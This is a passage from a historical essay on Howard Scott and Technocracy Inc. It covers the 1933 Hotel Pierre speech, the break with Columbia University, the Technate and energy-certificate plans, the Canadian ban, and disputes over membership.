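The speech also contains a mathematical rule that contradicts Scott's own figures. He said that over the past century population had grown as the square of time and available energy as the eighth power. The eighth power is the square raised to the fourth power, so if population grew tenfold, as he had just said, energy should have grown 10,000-fold. But he had put the increase in energy use at only 353-fold. Scott cannot have checked the rule against the figures he had read out minutes earlier, though it sounds carefully measured.

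The unemployment forecast failed too. In July 1933 Scott himself put the number of unemployed at 15 million, and in a February 1935 broadcast, after the eighteen months had ended, he put it at over 12 million.

Listeners seem to have minded the delivery more than the numbers. Allen Gordon, writing in a popular magazine in 1934, described Scott groping for words, sneering, and producing "a jumble of unfinished and half-baked sentences". The reprinted text is fairly clear, but somebody probably tidied it. In the reprint, Scott says his group's 14,000 words have done their work "too well perhaps", whereas Time quoted him boasting that they were the most potent 14,000 words anyone had yet written. American Heritage quotes a garbled warning about fascism that is also much easier to follow in the reprint. The speech people heard was probably closer to Gordon's description. After speaking, Scott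 refused to answer questions.

Scott later offered the excuses that he had got out of a sickbed to speak, that it was his first public address, and that someone had drugged him. No evidence supports the drugging claim, and he had already addressed the Statistical Association seven months earlier. The claim that he was ill is more believable, because eleven days after the dinner Lowell Thomas (1933), in *L. T. Sunoco Oil Broadcast*, told his radio audience that Scott was reported to have influenza.

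His followers came to see the evening as a test of character. Doll (1992) writes in the Technocracy Inc. pamphlet *Technocracy* that industrialists tried to hire Scott at a very high wage and that he refused their "platinum handcuffs". He may have had offers before the dinner, when bankers were courting him, but it is harder to believe that the speech prompted any.

### The break with Columbia

Columbia's president, Nicholas Murray Butler, had praised the technocrats' data in his annual report without endorsing their conclusions. Joseph Barker, a dean, later made the same distinction publicly, saying that the university was interested in the factual survey but took no responsibility for what individual technocrats concluded from it. The distinction was sensible, but Scott had made it nearly impossible to maintain by announcing his conclusions as findings of the survey.

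The disclosure of the group's funding made things worse. Scott said at the Hotel Pierre that his organisation had spent less than $1,200 on administration in 1932, but *Time* reported an outcry when people discovered that $5,700 a month in unemployment relief was supporting the work. On 18 January the *New York Times* reported that Butler denied any academic connection with the technocrats and said Columbia had no more to do with technocracy than with the Fourth Dimension.

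The project's leaders split less than a week later. On 20 January the John Day Company released *Introduction to Technocracy*, an authorised book meant to correct earlier overstatements. A later edition names Ackerman, Ward and colleagues (1933) as its editors. On 24 January the *Times* reported on its front page that Ackerman, Rautenstrauch, Jones and a fourth member, Henderson, had resigned. They said they disagreed with some of Scott's statements and were very concerned about the confusion over technocracy's aims. They said they would continue the research under another name.

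Scott announced that he accepted their resignations. He said he would find new quarters and researchers and might ask the public for money. He had lost the university, the draftsmen paid with relief funds and his best-known colleagues, but he kept the name "technocracy" and Hubbert's support.

### Why it fell apart so quickly

Henry Elsner counted the articles for and against technocracy in two newspapers over these five weeks. Adair reproduces his figures:

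| Week | *New York Times*, for | *New York Times*, against | *Detroit News*, for | *Detroit News*, against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–31 December | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 1–7 January | 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 8–14 January | 6 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 15–21 January | 3 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| 22–28 January | 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 38 | 6 | 19 |

Press opinion was already unfavourable before Scott spoke at the Hotel Pierre on the evening of 13 January. In the first three weeks, which mostly preceded the speech, 63 percent of the *New York Times* articles were against technocracy, compared with 72 percent after that. In Detroit the articles were overwhelmingly hostile before the speech and then nearly stopped. Charles Bonner, who later led a rival technocratic group, remembered the speech as the movement's crisis, mainly because Scott delivered it so badly. He may be right about its effect on supporters, but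 it did not turn the press against Scott.

The count starts after the *Herald Tribune* inquiry, so it cannot show how much damage the inquiry did. Publishers and broadcasters stayed interested in Scott for weeks afterward, which suggests that his past did not decide the public's view of him. It may have mattered more to his colleagues. Their statement complained only of confusion and of what Scott had said, but Ackerman and Jones had once believed he held a German doctorate and must have disliked reading that he did not. The false figures probably did the most harm among engineers, whom a plan for government by technical experts could hardly do without. Science News' *Organized Engineers Repudiate Technocracy* (1933) appeared on 28 January.

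Scott's refusal to say how change would come was a deeper problem that better figures and a better speech would not have fixed. "Technocracy proposes no solution," he wrote in December, though the same article described an economy without debt in which people received their incomes in units of energy. He told *The New Republic* in January that technocracy did not mean dictatorship by technicians, but also that only engineers and technologists had the knowledge to direct the change. According to the journalist Allen Raymond, he hinted in private that he had a method but could not reveal it in case the enemy found out. At the Hotel Pierre he said that technocracy had "no theory of the assumption of power". The critic George Soule had already remarked that inevitable change was particularly convenient, since nobody had to worry about bringing it about.

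The same vagueness had probably helped Scott in the autumn. *Time* reported that unemployed technicians saw technocracy as a new economic deal, while radicals saw it as a weapon against capitalism. Scott explained so little that both groups could keep hoping. By the end of January he had addressed the whole country but still had not told either group what to do.

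## Leading Technocracy Inc., 1933–1970

After the break with Columbia, Scott and M. King Hubbert founded a membership organisation, Technocracy Inc., with Scott as chief engineer and Hubbert as secretary. Scott later said that lawyers had drawn up the incorporation papers in the autumn of 1932 and that political pressure in Albany had delayed the charter. In March 1933 he testified in a bankruptcy court that the papers were still in preparation, that friends supported him, and that his lectures seldom paid more than his expenses.

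### The Continental Committee and the bayonets

His main rival was the Continental Committee on Technocracy, which had started as a publicity group for the Energy Survey. After the Columbia split, its members met Scott and asked whether he would run the movement democratically. By the account of Charles Bonner, one of its leaders, Scott said nothing. Eleanor Steele, whom Scott later married, answered for him that it would be democratic, "but Howard should always have the power of veto". Bonner was hardly neutral, but the story fits how Scott later ran things. (Steele died that December, while Scott was away on an organising trip.)

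The writer Harold Loeb became the Committee's executive director. He wanted an elected government to stay in charge and hand production to a technical department. Scott wanted a trained body of people ready to keep industry running when the price system collapsed.

The Committee and a Chicago group, the All American Technological Society, called a convention at Chicago's Hotel Morrison in late June 1933. They invited about twenty other groups, including Technocracy Inc. Adair found that Scott was soon inviting speakers himself, and that the convention's stationery carried his organisation's emblem, the Monad.

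*Time* reported on the convention under the headline "Bayonets for Technocrats" and quoted Scott as saying that "bayonets will line up those who wilfully refuse to join the movement". When the economist J. Kaye Faulkner asked Scott about this in 1964, he misquoted *Time*, giving Scott's words as a promise to win by "use of force and bayonets". Scott denied ever saying anything of the kind and said he had told the convention that Technocracy would never ask the public to indulge in "either ballots or bullets".

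*Time* enjoyed making Scott look ridiculous, so it may have sharpened the bayonets remark, but he could easily have said something close to it. General Westervelt, of the All American Technological Society, apparently found Scott too radical and missed the final banquet. Scott claimed in 1964 that Technocracy had never made any statement contemplating force, but this is hard to accept. A 1934 Technocracy Inc. pamphlet explaining how technocrats would come to power quoted him as saying that even the Supreme Court knew how to bow to "force majeure".

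The Committee claimed 250,000 members in May 1933, a figure Adair considers clearly inflated. It let its local groups make whatever alliances they liked, and other reform movements absorbed most of the groups. Loeb later directed a federally funded survey of productive capacity for $45 a week. Scott said he was surprised the Roosevelt machine valued "our erstwhile competitors so cheaply".

### Tours and study classes

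Scott made his first continental speaking tour in 1934. The next year he drew 10,000 people to the Hollywood Bowl, and in 1937 he spoke in 64 places, 30 of them in Canada. Technocracy Inc.'s own magazine reported audiences that year ranging from 260 in Grants Pass, Oregon, to 6,000 in Los Angeles. Most historians put the organisation's peak between 1938 and 1940. Sam Ott, who ran education for the section at Port Moody, near Vancouver, recalled visiting study groups six nights a week.

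New members took a course that met once a week for fifteen to twenty weeks. In Akron, Ohio, in 1938–39, the researcher A. W. Jones compared technocrats who had just started the course with others who had finished it. On a scale from 0 to 32, where a high score meant approval of corporate property, the beginners averaged 11.9, close to the general public, and those who had finished averaged 2.9. Jones attributed the difference to the course. But he compared two different groups, and people who disliked the lessons had probably dropped out, so the course may explain only part of the difference.

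### How the Technate would work

The textbook for these classes was *Technocracy Study Course*. It lists no author for the lessons, but followers credit Hubbert with much of it. He had already worked with Ackerman and colleagues on their 1933 introduction. The course appeared first as pamphlets, then as a book, which Technocracy Inc. last printed in 1947.

Lesson 21, which the *2010 On Line Technocracy Study Course project* (2010) reproduces, describes the Technate, which would divide all useful work into roughly 90 "functional sequences", such as transport, steel, education and public health. Superiors would appoint people to jobs within each sequence, and the public would elect nobody. When the post of sequence director fell vacant, the officers just below it would nominate candidates, and a council called the Continental Control would choose among them. This council would have about a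 hundred members, most of them sequence directors. It would also choose the Continental Director, who would serve until retirement unless two thirds of the council removed him.

The plan also replaced states and provinces with numbered squares of latitude and longitude. New York City was in 7340 and Chicago in 8741. A single continental police force would come under the armed forces, and investigators would settle disputes without juries or "scheming lawyers".

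The model for the Technate was the Bell Telephone system, which employed about 300,000 people. Its engineers were appointed, and technical decisions were not put to a vote. Bell is a good example of technical competence on a large scale, but its engineers, like the streetcar engineers in Scott's 1921 story, worked to a purpose that was already settled. The Technate's directors would have had to choose the purposes themselves, and the people affected could not have voted the directors out.

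### Energy certificates

Technocracy Inc. wanted to replace money with a certificate, which Fezer (1938), in *The Energy Certificate*, explained in detail. The system would work like this:

1. Engineers would measure all the energy that the continent converted over a production period of about 14 or 15 months.
2. They would subtract the energy needed to run, maintain and expand industry, and to provide common services such as local transport, public health and minimum housing.
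3. Every adult over 25 would receive an equal share of the remainder, whatever work he or she did. Younger people would get a maintenance allowance.
4. Each article would cost the energy used to make and deliver it. In Fezer's example, a man with 13,090 units buys a pair of size 11 shoes for 23 and has 13,067 left.
5. A machine would record the purchase, so that planners always knew what people had taken and what was in stock.
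6. Any units still unspent at the end of the period would expire.

Nobody could save, lend, give away or steal a certificate. Each also carried a code for the holder's age group, sex, workplace and place of residence. Fezer described it as a convenience that the authorities could trace a person's movements across the continent from his purchases.

An obvious objection is that energy certificates would create another price system, since people would have limited budgets and goods would have numbers attached, even if the numbers measured energy. The technocrats replied that money expresses value, which changes with scarcity, whereas the energy needed to make an article changes only when the way of making it changes. Money also circulates, accumulates and earns interest, and the certificates would do none of these things. This reply is good if the complaint is about debt and inherited fortunes,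 but buyers would still have to choose between shoes and shirts by comparing the energy charged for each with a fixed budget, and guiding such choices is much of what prices do.

Faulkner put to Scott the economists' objection that the plan had no theory of value or demand. Scott did not answer it directly in his two long letters. The closest he came was to say that Technocracy dealt with energy and production, which were measurable, and had nothing to do with philosophic values. Fezer had gone further, arguing that abundance would abolish value, as it had for air, which nobody buys or sells.

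But if goods were as plentiful as air, nobody would need a certificate. Fezer also left human effort out of the calculation, because it came to less than 2 percent of the energy used. A violin that took a craftsman 200 hours might therefore cost less than a steel bucket. Far more people would want violins than could have them, and the energy cost would not rise to discourage buyers. The planners would have to ration violins or train more violin makers. They could not decide which from sales records alone, and a theory of demand is meant to help with this kind of problem.

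### The Chief

Scott's title was Director-in-Chief, and members called him "the Chief". They saluted, and the organisation's colours were red and grey. On the 1937 tour Scott wore a grey suit and drove a grey car with red-lined wheels, and members began to copy him. Headquarters later turned the fashion into a programme of regulation suits and cars. Ralph Chaplin remembered Scott wearing a grey suit in Chicago in 1933, but Scott insisted that his suits were blue until after 1936, and Adair's dates support him.

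Technocracy Inc. did not admit members of political parties, though its members were free to vote. Under a policy statement that Scott signed in 1935, anyone who drew the organisation into politics faced expulsion. The statement also said that Technocracy might eventually take political action itself, and that this would have to be "the last political action". Members did not know the size of the membership or who sat on the board of governors.

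Newspapers called all this fascism, especially during the war, and with considerable evidence. Lesson 21 dismissed human equality and democracy as no help in designing a society. In 1937 the Vancouver members' magazine said that only about 3 percent of North Americans had brains developed enough to become technocrats. But Technocracy Inc. attacked fascism at home and abroad, and in 1956 Scott complained that the United States had "hooked up with every Fascist bum from hell to breakfast". No source reports that his uniformed followers beat up opponents. It is fair to call the organisation authoritarian, but "fascist" describes its style better than its aims.

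Around 1941, the uniforms and a burst of expensive advertising worried Margaret Mead enough that she asked Scott about them over dinner. He told her that members had pooled their savings to pay for the advertisements and that few people had responded. She concluded that the goals were unchanged and that there was "no sinister millionaire" behind the movement. Mead was a friend relying on Scott's word, but his explanation is believable, given that in 1947 the Vancouver section, which probably had a few hundred members, raised the last $19,000 for its building in about a month.

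### The collapse that did not come

Technocracy Inc. had predicted that the price system could not last beyond 1940. In May 1935 the Vancouver magazine announced that Scott had moved the date to as early as 1937. It told readers, "Howard Scott does not guess at things. He knows." By October 1936 the magazine had quietly changed the forecast to between then and 1940.

A severe recession did begin in 1937, but the economy recovered, and by 1940 the United States was producing more than it had in 1929. Money, wages and private business survived. The technocrats said the war had rescued the price system. War orders helped to end the Depression, but the forecast had included no exception for a war, and the United States entered the fighting only in December 1941.

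In 1964 Scott told Faulkner that Technocracy had never had any "philosophical predictions" about the inevitable collapse of capitalism, although his followers had spent the late 1930s preparing for a collapse at a predicted date. He may have felt that the word "philosophical" made his statement true.

### Total Conscription and the Canadian ban

Scott was an isolationist when the Second World War began. Within a day of Britain's declaration of war in September 1939, he telegraphed the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, to oppose conscription for any war outside North America. He warned that the continent's people would hold responsible any leaders who imposed it.

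Nine months later his organisation proposed Total Conscription, under which the government would call up all citizens aged 18 to 65, nationalise business, suspend profits, and abolish state and local governments. It would also suppress foreign-language media and organisations, and close bars. The programme would last until six months after the war. Technocracy Inc. later insisted that this was a patriotic war measure, separate from the Technate. But in July 1940 Scott had called it a "transitional device" for introducing the new social order, so critics had good reason to be suspicious.

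Technocrats announced the plan at Yorkton, Saskatchewan, in early June 1940, and the Canadian government banned the organisation on 21 June. Scott later said that King had promised his Quebec supporters not to introduce conscription, and that they forced him to impose the ban. King gave a different reason in the House of Commons on 16 July. According to Henry Elsner, whom Adair quotes, King said the group's literature showed that it aimed to overthrow the government by force.

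Scott's explanation leaves out his own telegram against conscription. It also fits badly with King's government taking powers that same month to conscript men for home defence. Quebec opinion may still have mattered, since the sharpest opposition there was to service overseas. King could quote remarks like the one about "force majeure" to support his charge, but there is no sign that the technocrats were planning an uprising.

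The police seized the Vancouver section's files, and Scott told Canadian members to accept the ban, which disappointed some of them. A few formed a Canadians for Victory Committee in 1942 and promoted Total Conscription without using the name Technocracy. King lifted the ban in October 1943. Adair dates the announcement to the 15th, while Scott dated it to the 12th.

On 31 December 1941, headquarters issued a press release urging Roosevelt to put Scott in charge of defence. Scott told Faulkner that a few over-enthusiastic members on the Pacific coast had placed the advertisements asking for this and that headquarters had stopped them, but the press release shows that headquarters had started the campaign. He was prouder of the Total Conscription advertisements, which he said ran to 14 million copies. He put their cost at over $50,000, while *Publishers' Weekly* guessed $100,000. He also said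 a Detroit car workers' local of about 20,000 members had endorsed the plan. Adair found the public reaction "uniformly critical".

### The motorcades and the revolt of 1948

Operation Columbia, in the summer of 1947, was the organisation's first major motorcade. Hundreds of grey vehicles drove from Los Angeles to Vancouver, with a grey aeroplane overhead and a war-surplus searchlight on a truck. Five thousand people in Vancouver paid a dollar each to hear Scott. The local section had prepared to sign up 500 applicants in half an hour. Its newsletter later reported 17 interviews a day over three weeks, which comes to about 360. Scott also spoke at Operation Golden Gate, a motorcade in California in July 1948 that probably drew about 400 grey cars and 2,500 technocrats.

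The motorcades also let discontented members from different cities meet. In September 1948, 25 of them signed a proposal in Chicago for annual board elections, published accounts and disclosure of the directors' names. Scott refused, then expelled the signers and at least 75 others. Headquarters called the affair a conspiracy and said elections would create "a continuous political struggle for power".

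A hundred of the expelled members sued, accusing Scott of taking excessive pay disguised as expenses, and in December a court ordered Technocracy Inc. to reinstate them. (This was probably New York's Supreme Court, a trial court, though Adair calls it the US Supreme Court.) The dissidents left anyway and founded a group called Technodemocracy, with 600 members. Technocracy Inc. was publishing eleven magazines around the time of the split, but only three by early 1950.

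Nobody has a firm figure for Technocracy Inc.'s membership, which Scott refused to disclose even to Faulkner. Adair repeats an estimate of about 8,000 members in 1948, after the peak. Some recent accounts, citing a 2015 article in *Wired*, claim more than half a million in California alone. That figure is not credible, because Elsner found sections in only 28 Californian places between 1938 and 1941, and each place would have needed an average of nearly 18,000 members. A section needed 25 to get a charter. Peak membership was more likely in the thousands or low tens of thousands. Adair thought that by the late 1960s no more than 50 to 70 people took part in the Vancouver section's activities over a year.

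### Toil and computers

In letters from 1964, at the end of his career, Scott wrote that he wanted automation to eliminate toil entirely, and that workers and owners would then disappear together. He despised efficiency experts such as Frederick Taylor, who had studied how to get more work out of labourers. "Who in hell wants to be efficient with a shovel," he asked. He disagreed with Marx for the same reason. He thought Marx wanted to put workers in charge when machines were about to make them unnecessary.

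Scott said toil would end when a society used 200,000 kilocalories of energy per person per day from sources outside the human body. In 1970 the United States used about 68 quadrillion British thermal units for some 205 million people, or nearly 230,000 kilocalories per person per day, and most adults still had to work for a living. Scott might have answered that the price system was wasting the energy on cars, but that would contradict his threshold, which implies that the amount of energy alone determines whether toil ends.

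Scott said that he had designed his continental accounting system before any computer could run it. He now thought that a technological society would have to make decisions "at the speed of energy transmission", because human deliberation would be too slow to control it. This is reasonable for balancing a power grid, where a delay of seconds can cause a blackout, but much less so for deciding whether to build the grid. Scott partly recognized this difficulty. He wrote that computers could solve nearly all of a corporation's problems, except that of finding someone who could ask them an intelligent question about design and direction.

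### Rushland and after

Soon after the split, Scott moved his headquarters to a farm at Rushland, Pennsylvania. Followers came to stay in the summer, more than thirty of them over the Labor Day weekend of 1964. Edward Blechsmidt, an old member, remembered Scott holding court over dinner. He found him friendly and brilliant, but liable to answer a question with twenty minutes of something "you couldn't even understand".

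Scott died on 1 January 1970, aged 79, without having trained a successor. His followers in Akron collected every speech they could find, and Technocracy Inc. published them in 1989 in a volume of about 2,000 pages.

Much of the recent interest in Scott comes from Elon Musk, whose grandfather Joshua Haldeman was a leader of the movement in Canada. Haldeman died when Musk was two, so the family connection is weak evidence that Scott's ideas reached Musk. Ira Basen, who made the 2021 CBC radio documentary *Welcome to the Technate*, thinks Scott would not have liked Musk because Musk is a capitalist. In the Technate, Musk would have had to give up his companies and live on the same number of energy units as everyone else.
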